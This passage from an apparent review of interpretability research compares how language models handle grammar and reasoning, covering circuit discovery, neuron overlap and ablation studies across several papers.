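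*Filling in the Mechanisms* found that common constructions, such as questions, acted as sources, meaning that directions learned from them also worked on other constructions. Rare ones, such as topicalization, acted mainly as sinks, meaning that they responded to directions learned from other constructions. Swaps also worked better when both sentences were about people or both were about things. So either the shared direction carries more than the grammatical variable, or the model uses it somewhat differently depending on the kind of noun.

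A learned direction can pick up quirks of the training sentences, because the search adjusts a weight for every unit until the swap produces the desired answer. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested for this using sentences with entirely different vocabulary. The results of distributed alignment search varied considerably on the new sentences, which suggests overfitting. Boguraev and colleagues had also checked their results on new sentences, but Kumon and Yanaka point out that these still shared some answer words with the training set.

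Kumon and Yanaka therefore relied mainly on activation patching, which requires no training. Besides seven filler-gap constructions, they studied *negative polarity items*, words such as "any" that need a suitable context. A normal sentence can start with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". They tested eight contexts that allow "any", including negation, conditionals and superlatives. As a control, they used sentences in which the model had to name the country of a capital city.

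They patched each component in both directions and combined the effects in one score. For "any", it is

score = log [ P(any after "No") / P(any after "The") × P(any after "The", patched) / P(any after "No", patched) ]

Suppose the probability of "any" is 0.10 after "No" and 0.01 after "The". If patching a component changes nothing, the score is log(10 × 0.1) = 0. If the patch transfers the whole difference, the two probabilities swap and the score is log(10 × 10), about 4.6. The score uses only the probability of "any" because the alternative, "some", is acceptable in both sentences.

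In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads stood out across the filler-gap constructions, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Early layers process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later layers use it to predict what comes next. The control sentences gave a different pattern, so the heads don't simply carry any earlier word forward. The other models also had a small group of shared heads, though in different layers. Increasing the activity of the identified components improved the models' accuracy on grammar benchmarks.

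The contexts that allow "any" showed no such common mechanism. Some of the important heads for negation were in earlier layers, and the highest-scoring components for conditionals differed from those for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these contexts depend on both meaning and structure, in proportions that vary by context. One linguistic theory explains nearly all of them by a single logical property. An earlier study of a smaller kind of network found signs of a shared mechanism, but these models don't appear to have one.

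Kumon and Yanaka also followed the filler-gap mechanism through training. Embedded questions, such as "knows who the teacher liked", are about 15 times as common in ordinary text as sentences such as "Who the dancer is listening to is you". Scores for the common construction were close to their final values after 4,000 training steps, but scores for the rare one were still below their final values after 10,000. The two constructions still ended up sharing a mechanism, so comparing units partway through training could have made them seem less alike than they turned out to be.

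The two filler-gap studies support each other. Patching shows that the same heads matter in each construction, but a head can carry different information in different tasks. Swapping a learned direction between constructions addresses that problem, although the direction may be overfitted. Because the methods have different weaknesses, they are unlikely to both point to a shared mechanism by mistake.

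The localizer gives a different result. In the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the seven filler-gap tests overlapped by only 13% on average, against 5% with other categories. For negative polarity items, the figures were 7% and 3%, which fits the absence of a common mechanism. The overlap among filler-gap tests may be low because the tests define errors differently. In one test, "The man knows who the teacher liked" is right and "The man knows that the teacher liked" is wrong. In another, "The man knows that the teacher liked her" is right and "The man knows who the teacher liked her" is wrong. A unit that is active when a filler has not yet been matched to a gap responds more to the right sentence in the first test and to the wrong one in the second. Because the procedure keeps only the units with the highest t-values, it would select this unit for one test and rank it near the bottom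 for the other, although both tests depend on it.

For agreement, by contrast, the overlap is high, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues made no swaps between kinds of agreement. One could learn a direction for number from pairs such as "The keys are" and "The key is", and then change its value from plural to singular while the model reads "The girls saw". If the model then prefers "herself" to "themselves", verbs and pronouns depend on one representation of number. If nothing changes, the units shared by the two kinds of agreement must do something else, such as responding to a word that doesn't fit.

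## Language and reasoning in language models

Grammar tests compare one rule of language with another. Two other studies compare language with abilities such as arithmetic, recalling facts or judging how someone feels. Both find that language tests and reasoning tests depend largely on different units, but they disagree about how much the language tests overlap with one another. Hanna and colleagues found only slightly more overlap among language tests than between language and reasoning tests, while Han and colleagues found about ten times as much among language tests as between the two kinds.

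### The brain networks behind the hypothesis

Both studies take their hypothesis from brain imaging. The brain's *language network* responds more to sentences than to lists of invented words. In the research that Hanna and colleagues summarize, it responds about equally to grammar and to word meaning, and to speech and writing. It doesn't overlap with the regions for theory of mind or for controlling attention and effort. Han and colleagues add three networks for different kinds of reasoning:

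- the multiple-demand network, for mathematics, logic and reading computer code
- the theory-of-mind network, for reasoning about what other people think and feel
- the intuitive physics network, for predicting how objects will behave

Brain damage provides some causal evidence for a division between language and reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites work on people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, suggesting that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language. However, *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes the brain's systems as partially specialized rather than fully isolated. Hanna and colleagues also mention critics who think the case for a separate language network relies too much on fMRI, or who stress how closely the network works with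 other systems.

Hanna and colleagues set out to test a proposal by Mahowald and others, who distinguish *formal* competence (getting the form of language right) from *functional* competence (using language to achieve something, which also takes reasoning and knowledge of the world). Mahowald and others suggested that language models might reason better if the two were as separate in models as they are in the brain.

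### Finding a circuit

Hanna and colleagues used five tests of each kind and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the average size of the circuit they found for each test, as a share of all connections in the model.

| Kind | Test | Example and expected answer | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": are | 0.71% |
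| Language | Pronoun gender | "Maria said that": she | 0.40% |
| Language | Negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has": never | 2.24% |
| Language | Category names | "Roses are a type of": flower | 4.75% |
| Language | Invented plurals | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two": trults | 2.08% |
| Reasoning | Giver and receiver | A sentence about Alice and Bob at a shop, then "Alice gave a bottle of water to": Bob | 3.24% |
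| Reasoning | Object colours | A list of coloured objects, then "What color is the textbook?": orange | 3.00% |
| Reasoning | Box contents | A list of objects in boxes, then "Box F contains the": apple | 4.54% |
| Reasoning | Later years | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18": 43 or higher | 1.05% |
| Reasoning | Capitals | "France, whose capital,": Paris | 0.99% |

The researchers also ran the capitals test in reverse, from city to country. They left out social reasoning because models of this size are generally poor at it.

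The units here are connections. Attention heads and MLP blocks pass information through the residual stream, so each of these components has a connection to every later one. A researcher can change what one component passes to one other while leaving everything else it passes on unchanged. Hanna and colleagues found each circuit in four steps:

1. Run the model on 500 items and on an altered version of each, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet".
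2. For each connection, estimate how much the score would change if that connection alone carried its value from the altered version.
3. Rank the connections by the size of this effect, ignoring its sign. A connection that works against the right answer is still part of how the model produces its answer.
4. Take connections from the top of the ranking until they recover at least 85% of the model's performance while all other connections carry values from the altered version.

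In step 2, ordinary attribution patching uses only the gradient on the original input, so its estimate can be badly wrong when the score levels off. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of a signal until the signal reaches 2, then stays flat. If the signal is 4 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, the swap lowers the score by 2. But the gradient at 4 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × (−4) = 0.

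Hanna and colleagues instead used *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. At signals of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the signal, −4, gives the correct −2. Real estimates aren't this exact. A common version of the method gradually moves the whole input from one version to the other, so every component changes at once.

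In step 4, the measure of performance is *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered input) / (full model's score − score on altered input)

In Hanna and colleagues' example for the invented plurals, the full model scores 3.51, the altered input gives −2.41 and the circuit scores 3.29. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore (3.29 + 2.41)/(3.51 + 2.41), or 0.96. Cross-task faithfulness applies the same formula to one test's circuit and another test's items.

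### Little overlap, even among language tests

If models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for different language tests should overlap a lot with each other and very little with circuits for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues found that language circuits overlapped with each other only slightly more than with reasoning circuits. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between circuits for two language tests, 0.11 between circuits for two reasoning tests, and 0.11 between a language circuit and a reasoning circuit. All three medians are well above chance, since most circuits simulated with random scores had an index below 0.02 with the real ones.

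The tests that did overlap had similar content. The two directions of the capitals test had an index of 0.43, and the three tests that require keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27. Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tests by their overlap with all the others, which put the later-years test with most of the grammar tests and category names with the tests about people and objects. Researchers disagree about whether knowing that a rose is a flower is part of language or part of knowledge about the world, so the placement of category names may be reasonable. The same argument doesn't explain the placement of the later-years test, which is plainly about numbers.

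An index of 0.15 is not as low as it looks, partly because differences in circuit size limit the index. For pronoun gender and category names, it could not exceed 0.08. Based on the average circuit sizes in the table, the maximum is about 0.33 for a typical pair of language tests and about 0.46 for a typical pair of one language and one reasoning test. The language tests therefore overlapped more, relative to the maximum possible, than the medians suggest.

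The other reason is that circuits for nearly identical tests don't overlap much either. Hanna and colleagues reworded the later-years test as a statement about prices and as a rising sequence of numbers. In Llama-3, the circuits for the three versions had overlap indices of only 0.25 to 0.31, about twice the typical overlap between language tests.

Even the same test can give different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the items of three standard tests 100 times and repeated the search each time. Small changes in the items or the settings led to very different circuits, partly because the effect of a connection varies greatly from item to item, even when measured exactly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a scoring method that gives circuits at least as stable as those from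 EAP-IG and about as faithful. It also finds that different sentence templates for one test lead to distinct circuits. Hanna and colleagues don't report split-half overlap, so it's hard to know how much of the gap between 0.15 and 1 is noise.

### What the circuits have in common

The reasoning tests are written in English, but this doesn't seem to explain their overlap with the language tests. Hanna and colleagues ran versions without sentences on Llama-3, such as "1842 < 18" for the later-years test, and the overlap was still low but above zero. Sums such as "25 + 3 =" gave a similar result.

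The overlap could also come from parts the model uses for every test, whatever the test measures. Every circuit included every MLP block in the model, and 69% of the connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another. These connections were spread over the whole depth of the model, so they can't all be early steps in reading the input.

Hanna and colleagues then removed this common network and compared what was left. The circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median Jaccard index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The number of shared connections must therefore have fallen by more than half, so the common network accounts for much of the raw overlap. In proportion to their size, however, the remaining parts of the circuits overlap almost as much as the full circuits did. The tests that overlapped most before the removal also overlapped most afterward.

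These figures don't quite fit the description of the experiment. If the connections shared by every circuit made up half of each circuit, any two circuits would have an index of at least 1/3. The researchers probably removed more than these shared connections, perhaps all connections between MLP blocks.

### Performing another test's task

Cross-task faithfulness separates language from reasoning more clearly, although the values are low.

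| Circuit found for | Performing | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A language test | Another language test | 0.11 |
| A reasoning test | Another reasoning test | 0.14 |
| One kind of test | The other kind | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

A typical circuit for one language test recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. But when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tests by which circuits could perform them, all five language tests fell into one group. The capitals tests formed a second group, and the remaining reasoning tests formed a third.

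The separation between kinds of test was clearer when the circuits were made of whole components, or of single values in the components' outputs, instead of connections. These circuits are much larger, and those made of whole components average about a quarter of the model. A larger circuit is more likely to perform any test because it leaves more of the model intact. That could explain why cross-task faithfulness was higher overall, but not why it was higher within each kind of test than between kinds.

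Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 10, their Jaccard index is 10/190, or 0.05. The first circuit may still perform the second test quite well if those 10 are the connections that test depends on most. If the circuits share 90 connections, the index is 0.82, but the first circuit may completely fail a test of verb agreement if it lacks the one connection that carries the subject's number to the end of the sentence.

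The measures can also disagree because a model often has several routes to the same answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this with a test that requires only copying. After "A B C D … A B C", the model should give D. They used the same test with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common. In each of five models, they searched for a circuit three times for each band and three times for a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits in total.

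The circuits for different bands differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without changing the result. The search apparently picked different but equally good routes each time. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

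To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. Direct ablation had shown that copying and recall used different components, and the circuit comparison showed differences in structure and function.

Low overlap between the circuits for two language tests therefore doesn't prove that a model uses different mechanisms for them. But if the model used one mechanism, by interchangeable routes, for all the language tests in the study by Hanna and colleagues, each test's circuit should have performed the other tests nearly as well as its own, as the circuits for rare and common words did. The median score on other tests was 0.11. Hanna and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a loose collection of language mechanisms, which the model combines differently for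 different tests. That seems about right, except that for most pairs of tests, the part the circuits share can't do much on its own.

### Forty-six tests in larger models

Han and colleagues used more tests, larger models and smaller units. Their six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and were trained further to follow instructions. The 46 tests cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. One physical test is about whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and one social test is about how someone feels after winning a competition. For each model, the researchers used only the tests on which it answered both versions of an item correctly at least 60% of the time. A model that guessed would get both right 25% of the time.

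The researchers used attribution patching to score the neurons inside MLP blocks at the last word before the answer. For each test, they kept the neurons that most supported the right answer, up to 0.1% of all neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). The overlaps in the table are Jaccard indices. The losses are the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers ablated one test's neurons during a different test.

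| Domain | Number of tests | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on tests in the same domain | Loss on tests in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

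In each of the six models, tests from the same domain overlapped at least 3.5 times as much as tests from different domains. To check whether the difference was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and remeasured the overlap each time. The shuffled labels almost never produced as large a difference as the real ones.

Formal reasoning has a large influence on the averages in the last row because its 20 tests supply 190 of the 290 pairs of tests from the same domain. Counting each domain equally lowers the overlap within domains from 12.9% to 11.4% and the ablation loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points, but the contrast with other domains remains large.

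The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating the neurons for one social test lowered scores on other social tests by 7.9 points and scores on tests in other domains by 2.0 points. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered scores on the social tests by 3.7 points. With only nine social tests, the 7.9-point drop was not statistically distinguishable from either of the other two. However, the neurons for different social tests overlapped significantly more with each other than with the neurons for tests in other domains.

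### Do the tests fall into four groups by themselves?

The averages depend on how the researchers sorted the tests. To see whether the neuron data would produce the same groups, Han and colleagues gave a clustering algorithm only the table of overlaps between tests. It linked each test to the five it overlapped with most, then merged the most similar groups until four were left.

They compared the result with their four domains using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how well two ways of sorting the same items agree:

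adjusted Rand index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of items that are grouped together in both sortings, and E is the value of S expected by chance. M is the number of pairs grouped together in a single sorting, averaged over the two sortings. The index is 1 for identical sortings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

For example, suppose the correct sorting of six tests is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, but the algorithm returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Four pairs are together in both sortings: 1 and 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6. The correct sorting puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together and the algorithm puts 7 together, so E = 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 and M = (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5. The index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32, even though only test 3 is misplaced.

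Han and colleagues got an index of 0.78, so the algorithm recovered most of the four domains. Because they set it to stop at four groups, this doesn't show that there are naturally four. A different stopping point might have separated code from arithmetic, or emotions from moral judgments, and those groups could be just as real.

### What the ablations can show

Ablating language neurons had almost no effect on the other domains, even though a model has to read the questions in every domain. Part of the explanation is that Han and colleagues ablated neurons by replacing their values with those from the altered item, which disrupts only what differs between the two versions. The sums "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same form, so ablating a neuron that deals only with grammar would change very little, even if the model needed it.

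Setting the neurons to zero avoids this problem. Han and colleagues did this in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and zeroing the language neurons still lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points. By contrast, in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues described earlier, zeroing the units from a sentence localizer left a model unable to finish a familiar phrase. So the neurons that affect the choice between "boy" and "boys" are evidently not the ones a model needs to process text at all.

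Zeroing also did much less damage within each domain.

| Domain (Qwen2.5-32B) | Loss within domain, values from the altered item | Loss within domain, zero | Loss in other domains, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Values from the altered item push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas zeroing only removes a contribution. After zeroing, the model could still do most of the physical and social tests, so other neurons must also carry the information needed for these tests.

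In one example of the effects on longer answers, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band that had spent days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model gave correct physics with grammatical mistakes when its language neurons were set to zero, and grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were. The researchers zeroed 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% to make these effects visible. A single example is weak evidence for a general pattern.

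### Shared vocabulary

Tests in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical tests contain words for objects and materials, and social tests contain words for people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these topics could cause the tests to fall into four groups even if the model did no physical or social reasoning.

Han and colleagues first looked at GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It got both versions of an item right 77% of the time on the language tests, but only 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. GPT-2 has some representation of what words mean, so if shared vocabulary were enough to group the tests by domain, GPT-2 should still group them that way. The units behind its tests did overlap 2.7 times as much within domains as between them, but this came mostly from the language tests. Without those tests, the ratio fell to 1.6,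 which was borderline statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that the grouping depends on being able to solve the tests, but noise could also explain the result. GPT-2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of an item. It barely responded to the difference between the versions, and attribution patching scores neurons by their response to that difference. The neuron scores could therefore be mostly noise, which would also hide any groups based on vocabulary. A better comparison would be a large model that understands the words well but can't do the reasoning.

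In their other check, Han and colleagues measured how similar the tests' prompts were, using four methods. They repeated the clustering with each measure of similarity in place of neuron overlap. Then they fitted a regression to all 1,035 pairs of tests:

neuron overlap = constant + β × (1 if both tests are in the same domain, otherwise 0) + γ × similarity of the prompts

If β is positive, tests in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict.

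| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Adjusted Rand index | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Words in common, with more weight on rare ones | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | Average meaning of the separate words | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| SBERT | Meaning of whole sentences | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen's input vectors | The model's own starting representation of each word | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of the measures came close to the 0.78 from neuron overlap, and β was significantly above zero in every case. Results from arithmetic are further evidence against a simple vocabulary effect. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic tests in different formats draw on the same neurons, even though "132 − 129 =" and "one hundred thirty-two minus one hundred twenty-nine equals" have no words in common.

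Still, β is much smaller with SBERT than with the other three measures, and SBERT was trained to match human judgments of similar meaning. Much of the domain effect may therefore be hard to separate from meaning. Some of the remaining 0.14 could also reflect meaning that SBERT doesn't capture, since no such measure is perfect.

The controls also cover only the prompts, not the answers. This matters because the researchers scored neurons just before the answer, by their effect on the choice between two answers. Arithmetic tests and many of the code tests end in a number, while the emotion tests end in words such as "joyful" or "sad". A neuron that helps the model choose between numbers would be in the set for most arithmetic tests, even if it takes no part in the calculation. Researchers could check for this by having every test end in the same pair of answers, such as "yes" and "no".

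The format of the tests is another possible cause of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tests show two solved examples and then ask about a third case. Three of the social tests, on emotions, manners and morals, use the same format. Some of the overlap among physical tests could come from neurons that use the examples to choose an answer. These neurons could also help explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. Comparing physical and social tests with and without this format would show how much it contributes to the overlap.

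### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues say the models' organization mirrors that of the human brain. Their evidence for the models is direct, but they did not scan anyone doing these 46 tests. They assigned each test to a brain network based on what earlier studies had found about that network, and they acknowledge that many of the tests have no brain data of their own. For instance, they classify judging whether it is immoral to let a colleague take the blame as a theory-of-mind test. This is plausible, but moral judgment might also draw on other parts of the brain.

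For example, both studies count category names as language, but Hanna and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which sorting objects into categories did not engage the language network. The border between language and social reasoning is also unclear. Understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words is an everyday use of language, but in people it relies partly on the same brain regions as theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models also use shared mechanisms for the two. Tests of such understanding might not fit neatly into either of Han and colleagues' domains.

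### Why the two studies differ

The studies used different units, and this alone could explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP block as one component and found that every circuit included every block. Han and colleagues looked inside the blocks, which have about 28,000 neurons each in most of their models, and found that different domains mostly used different neurons. Both results can be true of the same model. Han and colleagues didn't score attention heads, however, so their study would miss any heads that tests from different domains share. A circuit also has to run from the input to the answer, while Han and colleagues examined only the last position before the answer. Their results would therefore not show any processing of earlier words that the tests share.

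*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* uses a third approach, building a network that links skills, datasets and parts of the model. It reports clusters of modules with distinct mixtures of skills, but not the highly localized specialization found in some brains. This is consistent with large parts of a model serving many purposes while some neurons within them are more specialized.

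The studies also differ in model size. The largest model in the circuit study has 8 billion parameters, and the smallest in the neuron study has 24 billion. The smaller models also did poorly on some of the reasoning tests; OLMo, for example, got only 42% right on box contents. But size has no clear effect among the six larger models. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was 3.5 in the smallest of these, 4.3 in the largest, and highest (5.9) in a model with 32 billion parameters.

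The cut-off clearly matters. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The ratio of 1.4 at the loosest cut-off is about the same as the one Hanna and colleagues found between pairs of language tests and mixed pairs (0.15 to 0.11). Chance explains little of this change, because random sets with 5% of the neurons would have an index of only 2.6%. The most important neurons for a test tend to be specific to its domain, while many of the less important ones serve other domains too. A circuit has to recover 85% of the model's performance, so it includes many less important parts.

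The choice of language tests probably contributes as well. Hanna and colleagues used five quite different tests. Han and colleagues used eight, made up of the same five kinds and three versions of determiner-noun agreement ("this hat", "these hats"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that determiner-noun agreement tests like these share 69% of their units on average, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.53. If the three versions overlap that much in Han and colleagues' study, their 3 pairs contribute more than half of the 9.9% average over all 28 pairs of language tests. The other 25 pairs would then average about 5%, still well above the 1% overlap with reasoning. Han and colleagues could check this by recalculating the average from their existing data for only the five kinds of test that both studies used.

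## Shared parts in unrelated tasks

Han and colleagues found that tests from different domains share few neurons, but researchers who count attention heads or whole layer blocks have often found that even tests with little in common share most of their units. Some take this as evidence that the model solves the tests in the same way. The shared units could instead be parts that almost any task needs.

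### Copying a name and copying a colour

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 384 attention heads. One task is to identify an indirect object. After a sentence about Matthew and Robert at school, the model reads "Robert gave a ring to" and should continue with "Matthew". In the other task, the model reads a solved example, then a list with a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. (Hanna and colleagues included versions of both among their reasoning tests.)

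The researchers found the important heads by *path patching*, which changes only what one head passes to a chosen later part of the model. They started with the heads that most directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that most affect those, and so on back towards the input. Both tasks involved three steps.

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Find a repeated word | Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Largely the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
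| Use the repetition | Inhibition heads make later heads pay less attention to "Robert" | Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Largely the same mover heads copy the colour |

The two sets had 25 heads in common. The set for names also had three inhibition heads and a *negative mover*, which lowers the probability of whatever word it attends to. The set for colours also had three content gatherers. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues report is a Jaccard index, the 25 shared heads divided by the 32 heads that appear in either set. The shared heads make up nearly 90% of each set. Two random sets of this size would have about two heads in common.

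GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they attended to all three colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the four heads missing from the colour task to split all their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

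| Heads they changed | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the 93.7% figure doesn't show what GPT-2 could do by itself. The gain from the negative mover head is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the probability of the words it attends to. The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The analysis of the name task predicted this, so the two kinds of head seem to work together in the same way in both tasks.

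### Comparison with other tasks

If the overlap comes from a shared way of choosing an item from a list, tasks without a list should share fewer heads. Merullo and colleagues checked this with two more tasks, completing a year so that a war ends after it began and naming the capital of a country. Of the 18 parts in the circuit for years, three were also in the set for names and four in the set for colours. Of the 16 parts in the circuit for capitals, four were in both sets.

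These low figures are partly due to the method. Nine of the parts in each new circuit are MLP blocks, which could not count as shared because the search for the names and colours circuits covered only attention heads. Counting only heads, the years circuit shares three of its nine heads with the names circuit and four with the colours circuit, and the capitals circuit shares four of its seven with both. The overlap is still lower than between names and colours, but the gap is much smaller than in the published percentages.

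In larger versions of GPT-2, even the name and colour tasks shared fewer heads. The two tasks had five of their ten most important heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But some XL heads that mattered for the name task also acted as mover heads in the colour task, though they weren't among the most important there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more routes to the same answer. If so, two tasks could use different heads for the same kind of step, much as the networks in the study by Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice.

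### High overlap, low performance on each other's tasks

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied tasks that are related by design. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing strings of symbols, including copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and shifting its first symbol to the end.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers learned a mask over the model's neurons, much as Csordás and colleagues had done with weights. Neurons outside the mask stayed fixed at their average activity for that task. The method found the same neurons across different random seeds, and it recovered all of the relevant neurons in small networks whose circuits the researchers knew in advance.

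Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with indices between 0.36 and 0.42, but still performed poorly on each other's tasks.

| Circuit found for | Accuracy on reversing | Accuracy on swapping | Accuracy on shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swapping | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shifting | 0% | 0% | 95% |

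By contrast, the circuit for writing a string twice got 90% of copying items right. The copying circuit, the smallest of the ten, was poor at other tasks even though much of it lay inside the other circuits. So overlap didn't predict which circuits could do which tasks, and often one circuit could do another's task but not the reverse.

The way Mondorf and colleagues disabled neurons may explain some of the failures. A neuron that only represents the instruction "reverse" has about the same activity on every reversing item, so fixing it at its average for that task does no harm, and the search can leave it out of the circuit. When the circuit receives a swapping item, that neuron is still fixed at its value for "reverse".

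The copying circuit behaved as if this had happened. On swapping items, its output matched the full model's fairly well on average (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly at all (0.01) at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, so it apparently went on copying. A circuit could therefore contain all the machinery for another task and still fail at it because it has the wrong instruction. Averaging each neuron over items from all ten tasks would be a fairer test, because the search would then have to keep the neurons that represent the instruction.

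### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that studies like these two treat shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those parts. They propose that a circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same units recur from one prediction to the next, and *specific*, meaning that ablating a task's own units hurts performance on that task more than ablating another task's units does.

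They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect objects
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- easy multiple-choice science questions
- hard multiple-choice science questions

To measure consistency, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 items, and kept the top 10% for each item. The task's set consists of the units that appear in at least half of these item sets. Then

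reuse = average over items of (units in both the item's set and the task's set) / (units in the item's set)

If an item's set has 100 units and 80 of them are in the task's set, reuse for that item is 80%. Specificity was measured by setting units to zero, testing accuracy on 200 new items and computing the specificity gap described earlier. If ablating the addition units lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other tasks' units lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is only one point, even though the addition units clearly matter for addition.

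The researchers scored the units with EAP-IG, the gradient method that Hanna and colleagues used, and with *relevance patching*, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network's non-linear parts. The table shows the median reuse and the mean gap over models and tasks.

| Units | Scoring method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
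| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Heads and blocks are therefore consistent but not specific, while neurons are the reverse. The researchers found the same pattern when they set units to an average instead of zero.

### What whole blocks do to the result

Much of the result for heads and blocks comes from the MLP blocks, which are few and nearly always score highly under EAP-IG. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks, so the top 10% contains 24 units. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were blocks. Because there are only 26 blocks to choose from, any two items must share nearly all their units, and so must any two tasks. In both Gemma models studied, logical expressions and indirect objects had identical sets of units.

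Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 blocks, so the sets have room for heads as well as blocks, and any two tasks' sets shared only about half of their units. The specificity gap was still close to zero (−0.6 points). But each task's set in this model contains at least 16 of the 28 blocks, and the set for addition contains all of them. A model without most of its blocks is unlikely to answer any question, so the gap may be near zero only because both ablations leave the model guessing. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the heads in the sets are specific.

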